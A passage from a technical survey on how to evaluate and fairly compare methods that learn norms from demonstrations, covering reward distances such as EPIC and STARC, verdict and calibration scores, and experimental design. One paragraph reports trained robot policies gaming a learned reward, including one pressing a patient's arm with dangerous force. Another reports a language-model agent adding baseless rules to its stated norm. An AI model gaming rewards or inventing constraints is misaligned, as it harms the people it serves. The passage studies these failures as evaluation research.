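where η assigns any number to each state, γ is the discount factor and the expectation is over the next state s′. Ignoring discounting, suppose that η is 5 in one cell and 0 elsewhere. The agent loses 5 points for any action that leads into the cell and gets them back when it acts there, so it has no reason to change its route. But the reward records the loss for particular actions in the original layout. If a different action leads into the cell in a new layout, the agent gets 5 points there without having lost any.

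Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward must equal the true reward up to a constant to be reliable under all small changes to the dynamics and any change to the constraint limits. Demonstrations from one environment cannot guarantee this if there is more than one state and the form of the reward is unrestricted. Restricting the reward to a few features can guarantee it, provided that no combination of those features is equivalent to potential shaping or the cost of the constraint. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can check this condition with a matrix calculation before collecting any demonstrations.

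Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a learner can build constraints into the reward instead of inferring them separately. They report that this method is simpler but may generalise less well.

### New contexts

A norm may also forbid an act in one context and require it in another. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) simulates a waiter at a party on a 15×15 grid. The waiter must reach the kitchen. If any guests want a drink or a snack, it must first go to the nearest such guest. Otherwise, it must keep away from all guests.

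Guo and colleagues' learner separates the state, which is the waiter's position, from the context, which is what each guest wants. It learns several reward functions and a neural network that weights them according to the current state and context. Keeping the context separate saves computation. Five guests who each either want service or do not can produce 2⁵ = 32 contexts. Adding these contexts to the state would multiply the work per iteration by up to 32² = 1,024, while their method multiplies it only by the number of norms.

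In a harder simulation, a supply car follows a faster marathon runner. The car must go to a supply station if the runner stops there for a four-step break, and keep away if the runner passes by. Guo and colleagues compared their method with three standard IRL algorithms. With one station, all four learned to help the runner, but two of the standard algorithms did not learn when to keep away.

Only Bayesian IRL was fast enough to compare with the new method in tests with five guests or five stations. Both methods succeeded in the party task. In the marathon, the Bayesian learner helped less often. It never caught up with the runner, so its interruption rate never changed, and a low rate would not show that it had learned when to keep away.

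Guo and colleagues generated the training and test contexts in the same way, so their results do not show whether the network can handle an unfamiliar combination of requests. To test this, the designer has to hold out combinations for which the demonstrations still determine the right answer. Suppose that people may not step on the carpet when the host is in the room, unless an alarm is ringing. If the designer holds out every case with both the host and the alarm, the demonstrations fit the rule with or without the exception, and the test can only measure which version the learner defaults to.

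A better test holds out combinations that involve irrelevant features. The designer could add music and a lamp, giving 2⁴ = 16 contexts. For each combination of host and alarm, the learner would see demonstrations with the music and lamp both on or both off, and the test would use the contexts with only one of them on. Among rules that join simple conditions with "and", only "host present and alarm silent" fits all the demonstrations. A learner that has memorised whole contexts has no answer for the eight new ones. The norm forbids the carpet in two of these eight, so an agent that ignores the norm cannot pass.

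### What each kind of learner can carry over

The form of a learner's output determines much of what can transfer. The table assumes that the learner learned the right norm in the original environment and that a planner has an accurate model of the new environment.

| Output | New layout | New body | New context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Transfers if the labels name things such as "carpet" instead of cells | Transfers if the labels do not depend on the body | Needs a label for every relevant part of the context |
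| Intervals for listed norms | Transfers under the same condition | Transfers under the same condition | Starts again at [0, 1] for a context with no data |
| Reward function | Transfers if its features describe things and exclude potential shaping | Needs the same features and the same exclusion | Needs the context among its features |
| Constraint on states | Transfers if its features describe things | May be too strict for a more agile body | Needs the context among its features |

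Some methods, such as SafeQIL, return only a policy or a table of action values. A planner for a new body cannot reuse either as a norm, because both mix the norm with the task and the old body's movements. The designer can still test such a method in new layouts, but should report any retraining with new demonstrations separately, because the other methods do not receive that evidence.

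## Scoring rules, constraints and reward functions on one scale

Suppose three learners observe the same detours around the carpet. One returns the formula G ¬carpet, another a list with a single forbidden cell, and the third a table with a reward for every move. All three may have learned the norm, but we can't tell by comparing their outputs as written.

A designer can evaluate learned scoring rules, constraints and reward functions at three levels. A representation score compares a learner's output with the hidden norm written in the same form, so it works only within one family of learners. A verdict score compares how the learners label the same held-out steps. A behaviour score compares the agents that the same planner produces from each output.

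### Outputs that differ only on paper

The formulas G ¬carpet and ¬F carpet ("not eventually carpet") look different but mean the same thing. To avoid penalising such differences, the designer can evaluate both formulas on a set of traces (the sequences of labels that runs produce) and count how often they agree.

A formula's score depends on which traces it is tested on. With the single label "carpet", there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible ten-step traces, and the hidden norm G ¬carpet is true of only one. The useless formula "always false" therefore agrees with the norm on 99.9% of them. If the test set instead has equal numbers of traces that comply with the norm and traces that break it, "always false" scores 50%.

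For constraints, the designer can use the overlap score from Zhang and colleagues' maze maps, which divides the area forbidden by both the true and learned constraints by the area forbidden by either. This score treats all cells alike. A learner that forbids the carpet and an unused corner gets 1/2, and so does one that forbids the carpet and the middle of the detour, although the second leaves no way to reach the goal. The designer should therefore also count how many wrongly forbidden cells lie on permitted routes.

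Rewards are harder to compare because very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Potential shaping, which came up earlier as an obstacle to transfer, adds the term

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The potential Φ can be any function of the state (it is the earlier η with its sign reversed). Suppose that a learner has found a step cost of 1 and a carpet penalty of 3, and that Φ is 5 on the carpet and 0 elsewhere. Without discounting, the rewards are as follows.

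| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Onto the carpet | −4 | +1 |
| Off the carpet | −1 | −6 |
| Any other step | −1 | −1 |
| Straight route, total | −7 | −7 |
| Detour, total | −6 | −6 |

The shaped table gives a bonus for stepping on the carpet, but the agent loses that bonus when it steps off, so it still prefers the detour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that adding such a term never changes which policies are best. Any other added term can change them in some environment. The result covers every layout as long as the reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The earlier version lacked this guarantee because it attached an action's average effect to the action itself.

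A reward for progress can come close to potential shaping without matching it. In one test, Li and colleagues gave their deep Q-network 6 points for each step towards its goal and subtracted 6 for each step away. With their discount factor of 0.99, potential shaping would give 6d − 5.94d′ points for a move that changes the distance from d to d′. The network got 6d − 6d′, so each step carried an extra penalty of 0.06 points for every cell still to go. Ten cells from the goal, the extra penalty is 0.6 points, six times the ordinary step penalty, which makes waiting and long detours less attractive.

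### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced a distance that ignores shaping, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first converts each reward R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random and independently. The average over them cancels any potential. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

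D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 between two rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, 0.71 between uncorrelated rewards, and 1 between exact opposites.

The next table applies this to the walled carpet room, where the true carpet penalty is 3. It assumes no discounting, an agent that can stay at the goal without losing points, and equal weight for all 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of cells.

| Learned carpet penalty | EPIC distance from the true reward | Six-step detour | Ten-step detour |
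|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | Crosses the carpet | Crosses the carpet |
| 1.9 | 0.07 | Crosses the carpet | Crosses the carpet |
| 10 | 0.10 | Takes the detour | Takes the detour |
| 3 (true) | 0 | Takes the detour | Crosses the carpet |

In the original room, the penalty of 10 leads to the right route and the penalty of 1.9 does not, yet EPIC ranks 1.9 as closer. With the longer detour, the ranking matches the behaviour. A small reward distance does not guarantee the right route in the testbed's rooms, though the distance can reflect behaviour in rooms outside the testbed.

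Gleave and colleagues prove that the reward lost by planning with the wrong reward function is at most

16K‖R‖(1 − γ)⁻¹D

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K is large when the chosen transitions under-represent those the agents would make. With eight cells, four actions and all transitions weighted equally, K could be as high as 256. If γ is 0.9, the limit for the learned penalty of 1.9 is then more than 4,000 points, although no policy in this room could lose more than 40. The theorem shows that the loss shrinks to zero with the distance, but it gives no useful limit here.

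EPIC also needs rewards for moves that no agent can make. In the walled room, only 16 of the 64 pairs of cells are single moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC therefore evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where they may be inaccurate. The paper's distance, DARD, relies on transitions that are closer to possible ones.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a 10×10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the standard form so that missing transitions distort it less. They also used SRRD to identify which agent's behaviour a reward came from. Under SRRD, rewards from the same agent were closer together, and rewards from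 different agents further apart, than under the existing distances. SRRD is therefore promising for gridworld testbeds, where most pairs of cells are not neighbours.

### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe a family of distances that use the environment's transition probabilities. Each one takes three steps:

1. It removes shaping, along with any differences between the possible outcomes of an action that leave the action's average reward unchanged.
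2. It divides each reward by its size, so that scale does not matter.
3. It measures the distance between the results.

A STARC distance of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies in that environment in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance gives both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. EPIC does not give a lower bound on this loss.

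One experiment compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between the measured distance and the reward actually lost was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance built with the same norm. Other choices of norm reduced the correlation for an EPIC-style distance to as little as 0.052, so a comparison should state which version of a distance it uses.

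Distances estimated from samples can also be far from their true values. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a version that differed only by shaping. The distance should have been 0, but the estimate was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2. The test rewards were still in the correct order, so the estimates are better for ranking learners than for judging a single learner.

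The standard version in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) halves the distance so it runs from 0 to 1. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives unrelated rewards a value of 0.5. That appears to be an error, because two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart, and half of that is 0.71. A learner with a distance of 0.6 is therefore slightly better than chance.

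A testbed may not need learners to rank all policies correctly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders its measures from the weakest, which requires only the same best action, to the strongest, which requires a match with the full reward structure. A learner that always avoids the carpet but misjudges which of two violations is worse would do well on the weakest measure and lose points on the strongest.

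All these distances require a true reward for comparison, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for offline evaluation when one is available. A prohibition has no true reward, so the designer has to choose a penalty to represent it. In the walled room, penalties of 3 and 100 are 0.15 apart under EPIC, more than the distance between the true penalty and either of the wrong ones, 1.9 and 10. The choice of penalty could determine which reward learner ranks first, and the distances still cannot score a formula or an interval.

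### Turning every output into verdicts

To compare different families, the designer can collect held-out steps, each with the history that led to it, and have every learner label them as forbidden or permitted. The hidden norm supplies the correct labels. The next table shows how to convert each kind of output into these labels.

| Output | A step counts as forbidden if | What the conversion loses |
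|---|---|---|
| Formula | It makes the formula impossible to satisfy | The seriousness of the violation, and duties without a deadline, which no single step can break |
| Constraint | Its cost is above 0.5, or its ζ value is below 0.5 | The strength of the constraint, and any limit on total cost |
| Reward function | It loses more under the learned reward than under the task reward, by at least a set margin | Norms that the learned reward makes worth breaking |
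| Belief interval | The midpoint for a matching norm is above 0.5 | The width of the interval |
| Policy | The policy almost never takes it | The difference between a forbidden step and a pointless one |

Once a run breaks an "always" formula, the formula remains impossible to satisfy at every later step. The histories should therefore comply with the formula up to the step in question, or the checker should restart after each violation.

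The reward conversion compares losses because a low reward alone may have nothing to do with a norm. Suppose the learned reward deducts 1 point per step and 3 points for carpet, and the agent is on the cell before the carpet. From there, the detour deducts 5 points in total and crossing the carpet deducts 6, so stepping onto the carpet has a loss of 1 relative to the best choice. Stepping back towards the start has a loss of 2. Any threshold on these losses that flags the forbidden step onto the carpet would also flag the pointless step back.

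Under the task reward alone, stepping onto the carpet loses nothing and stepping back still loses 2. Subtracting these task losses leaves 1 for the carpet and 0 for the step back, so a margin of 0.5 separates them. Potential shaping does not change the result, because it shifts the value of every action in a cell by the same amount. But the verdict depends on the room. With the ten-step detour, crossing is the best choice under both rewards, so the same learned penalty gives the verdict "permitted".

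Some IRL methods return rewards on an arbitrary scale, so the designer should first rescale them, for example by setting the learned penalty for an ordinary step to 1. The designer should then set the margin using practice norms that do not appear in the test, because tuning it on labelled steps for the hidden norm would give the learner information that the others lack.

The interval rule also involves a choice. An interval of [0.6, 0.9] for "carpet is forbidden" has a midpoint of 0.75, so the rule in the table forbids the carpet, but Olson's threshold of 0.9 would not. The intervals [0, 1] and [0.5, 0.5] both have a midpoint of 0.5, so both lead to "permitted". The designer could let learners abstain when an interval is wide, but should then report how often they do, because a learner can raise its accuracy by abstaining on the hard cases.

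### One hundred test steps

Suppose the test contains 100 steps, of which the hidden norm forbids 20. Accuracy is the share of steps that the learner labels correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on the forbidden steps and its accuracy on the permitted steps.

| Learner | Forbidden steps caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
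| Permits everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0.5 |
| Forbids everything | 20 | 80 | 20% | 0.5 |
| Catches half, with no false alarms | 10 | 0 | 90% | 0.75 |
| Catches all, with many false alarms | 20 | 20 | 80% | 0.875 |
| Makes a few errors of both kinds | 18 | 4 | 94% | 0.925 |

A learner that permits everything has learned nothing, but it has the same accuracy as one that catches every violation and raises 20 false alarms. Balanced accuracy distinguishes the two. The learner in the bottom row has a balanced accuracy of (18/20 + 76/80)/2 = 0.925. With only 20 forbidden steps, the standard error of that figure is about 0.036 even if all the steps are independent, so the test could not reliably distinguish the bottom two learners.

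Balanced accuracy does not make up for easy test cases. If all 80 permitted steps are far from the carpet, a learner that forbids the carpet and every cell around it gets a perfect score. The designer should include near misses, such as walking beside the carpet or crossing another floor covering of the same colour. For norms that depend on history, the test set should include the same step after a history that permits it and after one that forbids it.

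Graded outputs also need a score for calibration, or how well the stated probabilities match what happens. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a step is forbidden and the truth, coded as 1 if the step is forbidden and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose three learners all give the labels in the bottom row of the table but state different probabilities.

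| Probability for flagged steps | Probability for other steps | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.060 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.172 |

A learner that gave every step a probability of 0.2, the true share of forbidden steps, would score 0.160. The learner in the bottom row does worse, despite a balanced accuracy of 0.925, because it assigns far too little confidence to its many correct labels. For belief intervals, the designer can use the midpoint as the probability but should also report the average width, which the Brier score does not measure. Reward learners need a further rule that turns losses into probabilities, again fitted on practice norms.

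A testbed can compare whole trajectories instead of single steps, which suits duties that no single step breaks. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scores a learned reward with a coefficient called TAC, which compares how the learned and true rewards rank a set of trajectories. The paper avoids training agents because that would take too much computation, and because an agent's behaviour reflects only the trajectories that the reward ranks highest. A norm testbed could usefully pair trajectories that reach the same goal in the same number of steps, where only one breaks the norm, so that a preference for the compliant one cannot come from the task.

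### When behaviour and the learned norm disagree

To score behaviour, the designer has to use the same planner for every output. Given a formula, the planner can first minimise violations and then maximise the task reward. Given a constraint, it maximises the task reward without taking forbidden steps. Given a learned reward, it maximises that reward directly. Given a list of norms, it obeys each one whose interval passes the threshold. The designer then scores the agents on task success and violations, either separately, as with the 2022 benchmark's violation rates, or together, as with NormGym's joint success.

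An agent can behave well even when it has learned the wrong norm. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that can go to state A, B or C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learner wrongly ranks C above B. The agent still goes to A, so its behaviour is perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst option.

The other two levels reveal this mistake before A disappears. If the true rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the learned ones are 2, 0 and 1, and all three destinations count equally, the EPIC distance is 0.5. If the hidden norm forbids C, a verdict on moving to C when A is closed would also reveal it.

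An agent may also know the norm and still behave badly. Li and colleagues' small Qwen model, for example, learned to judge most of the other agents' moves correctly under unseen norms, but its joint success stayed at zero. Passing a model's stated norm to a common planner would remove navigation errors, but the test would then no longer measure the model's own ability to act on the norm. A comparison that includes language models should therefore report their behaviour with and without the planner.

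A behaviour score also detects only the faults its designer thought to check for. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests methods in which a language model writes a reward function, an agent trains on it, and the model revises it based on the results. In one suite of humanoid robot tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the official reward for walking or crawling. The two human raters, both authors of the paper, judged all nine unnatural. Scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much reward. In another suite, a robot that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

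A norm testbed has the same weakness if its checker tests only the hidden norm. An agent might avoid the carpet by pushing a bystander out of the way, and nobody would know without watching the run. The designer should review a sample of high-scoring runs from every learner.

A reward distance cannot replace this review. Gleave and colleagues found that the EPIC distance predicted the success of trained policies, but their theorem gives only an upper bound on the loss, so a reward far from the intended one may still lead to good behaviour. Training can also fail on a good reward, and the distance would not reveal this.

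### Language models as judges of stated norms

When an agent states its norm in ordinary language, a judge has to interpret the statement. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to compare each NormGym agent's belief with the hidden norm at every step, for a total of 70,000 judgments. It rated each belief from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (the same rule in other words). A belief with the right behaviour and the right feature but the wrong specific rule, such as the wrong door, would get a 5.

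Thirty people checked the judge, each assessing ten of its ratings. The median answer was "agree", the second-highest of five options. People agreed or strongly agreed with 70% of the ratings and disagreed with 14%. However, they saw the judge's rating and explanation before answering, and a plausible explanation may have persuaded some of them. Asking people to rate the beliefs without seeing the judge's answer would provide stronger evidence. The judge, Sol, was also one of the agents under test, so it rated its own beliefs. A second judge from another developer could show whether this affected the ratings.

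A belief can get a 6 on this scale even if it adds an incorrect constraint to the correct norm. For example, Claude Opus 5 correctly described a queue that had to bend to the left, but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. These additions would barely affect the rating, even though they could block permitted routes in another building.

Sol's classification of the individual rules in each final belief shows such additions more clearly. Of Opus's rules, 43% had no basis in the norm or the task and another 29% only repeated the task instructions, so at most 28% described the norm correctly or in part. The figure for Sol's own beliefs was 34%, although Opus had the higher joint success, possibly because Opus often listed four or more rules. Extra rules lower the score even if a belief contains the whole norm, so one correct rule out of four scores 25%, compared with 50%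 for one out of two.

Scoring verdicts avoids having to judge the wording of a belief. A separate model could receive only the agent's final belief and label the same 100 steps that the other learners label. An unnecessary rule would lower the score only if it led to false alarms, and a correct rule would not lose points for unusual wording. The labelling model would make mistakes, but the designer could measure these by giving it the true norm. If its balanced accuracy with the true norm were only 0.95, an agent whose belief scored 0.93 would have lost little through its own misunderstanding.

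## Running a fair comparison

A comparison can be unfair even when all methods are scored on a common scale. If a constraint learner receives the step cost in the carpet room and a logical learner does not, the constraint learner may win for that reason alone. The designer should first decide what kind of comparison to run, then equalise or report everything else.

### Representations, algorithms or complete systems

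| What competes | What stays the same | What a win means |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | The inference method, inputs and planner | Formulas, constraints or rewards suit these norms better |
| Inference algorithms | The candidate norms, inputs and planner | One procedure finds the right candidate more often or faster |
| Complete systems | The hidden norms and the test | One package works better here, for reasons that remain open |

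To compare representations, the designer could write one Bayesian learner and run it three times, once each with formulas, sets of forbidden cells and penalties as its candidates. To compare inference algorithms, the designer could fix the candidates, such as the 930 norms in Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' grammar, and let each algorithm choose among them. A learner with another form of output would need a conversion, which becomes part of the method under test. In their 2024 survey, Liu and colleagues consider one such conversion, recovering a reward by IRL and turning it into a constraint, but doubt that this is simpler than learning the constraint directly.

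Comparing complete systems helps someone who has to pick a program. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) accept default settings for this purpose, but point out that such a test does not compare the underlying algorithms.

Even two implementations of the same algorithm can behave differently. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents small diagnostic tasks for reward and imitation learners. In two of them the agent can end the episode early, but each step earns a point in one task and loses a point in the other. Two implementations of an adversarial imitation algorithm matched the expert when steps earned points and did worse than random actions when steps lost them. A third implementation had the opposite bias. A norm testbed whose episodes end at the goal could therefore favour an implementation that tends to finish early,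 regardless of what it has learned about norms.

### Inputs to equalise or report

| Input | How to equalise it | Who often has more |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Give every learner the same recordings of positions and actions | Language models that also receive images |
| Propositions and features | Use one list, including irrelevant entries | Logical learners with labels taken from the norm |
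| Dynamics | Give every learner the same transition model or simulator | Constraint learners such as Scobee and Sastry's |
| Task reward | Give it to all learners or to none | Constraint learners |
| Sanctions | Record them in the same detail for all | Learners designed to use punishment |
| Interaction | Allow the same number of steps, and count violations during practice | Learners that use trial and error |
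| Tuning | Try the same number of settings on the same practice norms | The designer's own method |
| Computation | Set one time limit and allow one answer | Searches that return many candidates |

Tuning needs particular care. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms that learn from recorded behaviour, using 114 datasets. In 92% of the pairs of algorithm and dataset, settings such as the learning rate caused more variation than the random seed. Tuning also reversed the order of two algorithms. On the robot and navigation tasks, most of the improvement from tuning came within 25 to 50 trials, but the algorithms' ranking took longer to settle.

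Designers usually know their own method best and tune it most. Patterson and colleagues reran a well-known comparison between the then-new soft actor-critic (SAC) and an older algorithm, DDPG, on the half-cheetah robot. They matched SAC's published average only after adding 10,000 random steps at the start of training, which the original paper had not mentioned. When they tuned DDPG and left out the random steps for both algorithms, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better.

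They recommend that every algorithm get at least the same number of settings. For example, a learner with one parameter might try six values, while a learner with two might try three values of one combined with two of the other. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) adds that researchers should ideally tune and compare algorithms in separate environments. In a norm testbed, the practice norms used to set verdict margins can also be used for tuning. Tuning three learners with 50 settings each, on five practice norms from each of three classes, takes 2,250 runs.

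Learners should also get the same number of attempts. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper on training language models with automatically checked answers, warns that researchers often allow the trained model many attempts at each problem and the original model far fewer. Several prominent gaps between the two models shrink or disappear when the conditions are equal. Similarly, Kasenberg and Scheutz's search returns several formulas, so an experimenter who scores only the one closest to the hidden norm gives the search several attempts. Each learner should submit one answer without seeing the ground truth.

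### With and without the extra information

Some inputs cannot be the same for every method, because one method may need information that another cannot use. *AFABench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that choose which measurements to take before making a prediction, has a similar problem because some of its methods train their own predictor and others need an external one. It therefore reports one set of results with a shared predictor and another with each method's own predictor, where it has one.

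A norm testbed can treat the task reward in the same way.

| Learner | Without the task reward | With the task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint learner | Estimates the reward from recordings in rooms without carpet | Uses it as usual |
| Reward learner | Infers the whole reward as usual | Keeps the task reward fixed and infers only an added penalty |
| Logical learner | Compares the demonstrators with a random agent | Compares them with a norm-blind agent that pursues the reward |
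| Evidential learner | Gives every detour the same mass | Gives longer detours more mass |

If the constraint learner receives recordings from rooms without carpet, the other learners should receive them too.

The builder of a constraint learner could object, with some justification, that removing the task reward tests a method nobody proposed. Liu and colleagues explain in their 2022 benchmark paper that ICRL methods assume a known reward because many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour.

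Running each method with and without the task reward measures how much it depends on that reward. Suppose the constraint learner recovers 80% of the norms with the task reward and 50% without it, while the reward learner recovers 70% and 65%. The constraint learner is the better choice for someone who knows the demonstrators' goal, and the reward learner is better for someone who has to guess it. Averaging the two conditions would put the reward learner slightly ahead, at 67.5% against 65%, and hide the reason for choosing either.

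A poor substitute for the reward could still make the constraint learner look worse than it is. The designer can check this by supplying the true reward with errors of increasing size, such as a step penalty that is 10%, 50% or 100% too large. If the learner's score falls only when the errors are large, a rough estimate of the reward is good enough.

Designers who are testing their own method can also give the extra information only to its rivals. Patterson and colleagues recommend this kind of handicap when an equal comparison would take too much computation. If the handicapped method still wins, its lead is probably smaller than it would be in an equal comparison.

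Some methods cannot run without a particular input. Freire and colleagues greyed out the cells in their results where a method could not run. Scoring those cases as zero would be misleading, and so would an average that covers different tasks for different methods.

### Matching demonstrators with learners

The choice of demonstrators can also favour one family of methods. The 2018 comparison by Kasenberg and colleagues, for example, tested each method with only one kind of demonstrator. Omi and colleagues found that algorithm rankings changed depending on whether the recordings came from humans, scripted controllers or trained agents. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The average τ was about 0.17 across pairs of sources, compared with 0.26 for random groups of datasets of the same sizes. Their tasks did not involve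 hidden norms, but norm learners rely on even stronger assumptions about demonstrators.

Three types of demonstrator would give each family some conditions that suit it and some that do not:

- **Norm-governed demonstrators** obey the norm however long the detour is, except on a fixed share of runs when they ignore it.
- **Reward-driven demonstrators** treat a violation as a penalty and weigh it against the extra steps.
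- **A mixed group** supplies half its runs from each type, without labels.

The designer should match the violation rates of the two types of demonstrator, or the comparison will mix the effect of type with the effect of reliability. In the walled carpet room with a two-step detour, norm-governed demonstrators cross the carpet on 10% of runs if they ignore the norm on 11%. Reward-driven demonstrators cross equally often if the carpet penalty is 4.2 points. When the detour adds six steps, the norm-governed demonstrators cross on only 11% of runs, but the reward-driven ones cross on 86%. The recordings should therefore include detours of different lengths, with the violation rates matched over the whole set.

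The hidden norm is the same for all three types of demonstrator, so the correct verdict on each step is also the same. Behaviour scores need separate oracles for norm-governed and reward-driven demonstrators, because the two types behave differently when the detour is long. For the mixed group, the designer must choose an oracle in advance.

All these demonstrators choose routes with probabilities proportional to exp(−cost), as maximum-entropy learners assume. The designer should repeat part of the experiment with demonstrators who follow another rule, such as to keep using the first permitted route they find. The designer should also record demonstrators who follow no norm. Any norm a learner returns from those recordings is a false alarm.

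### Reference agents

Behaviour cloning is a useful addition to the norm-blind agent and the norm oracle. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrated action in each state, without inferring a norm or a reward. If a learner does no better than behaviour cloning after the carpet moves, the result is not evidence that it learned more than a route.

The cloning agent needs tuning too. In Freire and colleagues' tests, it often came close to the best possible score but did little better than random on two tasks with large continuous state spaces. Earlier studies often ranked cloning near the bottom. But when Omi and colleagues tuned it, it ranked near the middle on robot and navigation tasks, and a version trained on the highest-scoring recordings came first on Atari games.

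The norm-blind agent and the oracle also provide a scale for the other scores:

rescaled score = (learner − norm-blind agent) / (oracle − norm-blind agent)

If the norm-blind agent complies by accident in 40% of episodes, the oracle succeeds in 90% and a learner succeeds in 65%, the learner's rescaled score is 0.5 because it is halfway between the other two. In NormGym, the norm-blind agent already scores 0% and the oracle 100%, so Li and colleagues' figures need no rescaling.

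### A design with 108 conditions

The following design varies four factors independently.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Demonstrators | Norm-governed, reward-driven, mixed |
| Number of demonstrations | 1, 4, 16, 64 |
| Average share of runs with a violation | 0%, 10%, 30% |
| What the norm depends on | Place, history, other agents |

There are 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 conditions. With 20 norms per condition and three learners, the experiment takes 6,480 runs. Each class has its own 20 norms, which appear in all 36 conditions for that class, so the experiment uses 60 different norms.

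At a violation rate of zero, the penalty must be so high that reward-driven demonstrators never cross the carpet. All three types then produce the same recordings, so 24 of the 108 conditions repeat others. The designer can drop these conditions or keep them to test the software. Given identical recordings and random seeds, a learner should return identical answers, so any difference points to a bug or to a program that has access to the demonstrator's type.

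Computing time may be the main constraint. Each learner runs 2,160 times. Kasenberg and Scheutz's search averaged nine hours per run on the cleaning task, and at that rate one learner would need more than two years on a single machine. Giving every learner the same time limit keeps the comparison feasible, and recording each learner's best answer after a minute, an hour and several hours shows whether the ranking depends on that limit.

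### What 20 norms can show

Suppose learner A succeeds on 12 of the 20 norms in one condition and learner B succeeds on 10. A success rate near 50% on 20 norms has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points. If A and B had each faced a different set of norms, the difference between their success rates would have a standard error of about 16 points, so a 10-point gap would be quite likely by chance.

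Testing both learners on the same norms reduces this error. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) uses the standard formula for the variance of a difference between two scores, X and Y:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

If both learners tend to fail on the same norms, their scores have a positive covariance, which reduces the variance of the difference between them. Suppose that, out of 20 norms, both learners succeed on nine, only A succeeds on three, only B succeeds on one, and neither succeeds on the other seven. The standard error of the difference is then about 10 percentage points, compared with 16 if the scores were treated as independent.

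That is still too large to support a 10-point gap. Only the four norms on which the learners disagree help show which is better, and four tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 3 to 1 62.5% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) applies to paired robot runs. To get below the usual 5% threshold, A would have to win at least six disagreements and lose none, a gap of 30 points in a condition with 20 norms.

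Both learners need the same recordings, layouts and starting positions for pairing to work well. Patterson and colleagues suggest separate random seeds for the environment and the learner. With a single seed, a learner that draws more random numbers during startup could end up in a different room from the other learner.

### Pooling across conditions

Averaging over conditions reduces the error further, but the runs for one norm are not independent. A learner that lacks the right label for a norm may fail in all 36 conditions. If each of n norms appears in k conditions, the variance of the average difference is approximately

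(τ² + σ²/k) / n

where τ² measures how much the true difference between the learners varies from norm to norm and σ² is the remaining variance. More conditions reduce only the second term, while more norms reduce both. The next table splits the variance of 0.19 from the example above into τ² = 0.04 and σ² = 0.15.

| Comparison of two learners | Norms | Conditions per norm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
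| One condition | 20 | 1 | 9.7 points |
| One norm class | 20 | 36 | 4.7 points |
| One demonstrator type | 60 | 12 | 3.0 points |
| Whole design | 60 | 36 | 2.7 points |

A 10-point gap over the whole design would therefore be strong evidence. Treating all 2,160 pairs of runs as independent would give a standard error of 0.9 points, a third of the correct value.

A smaller design could be nearly as precise. With two demonstrator types, two sample sizes, two violation rates and all 60 norms, it would have 24 conditions and 1,440 runs, and the standard error would rise only from 2.7 to 3.1 points. A designer with limited computing time should therefore cut conditions before cutting norms.

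### The norm as the unit of replication

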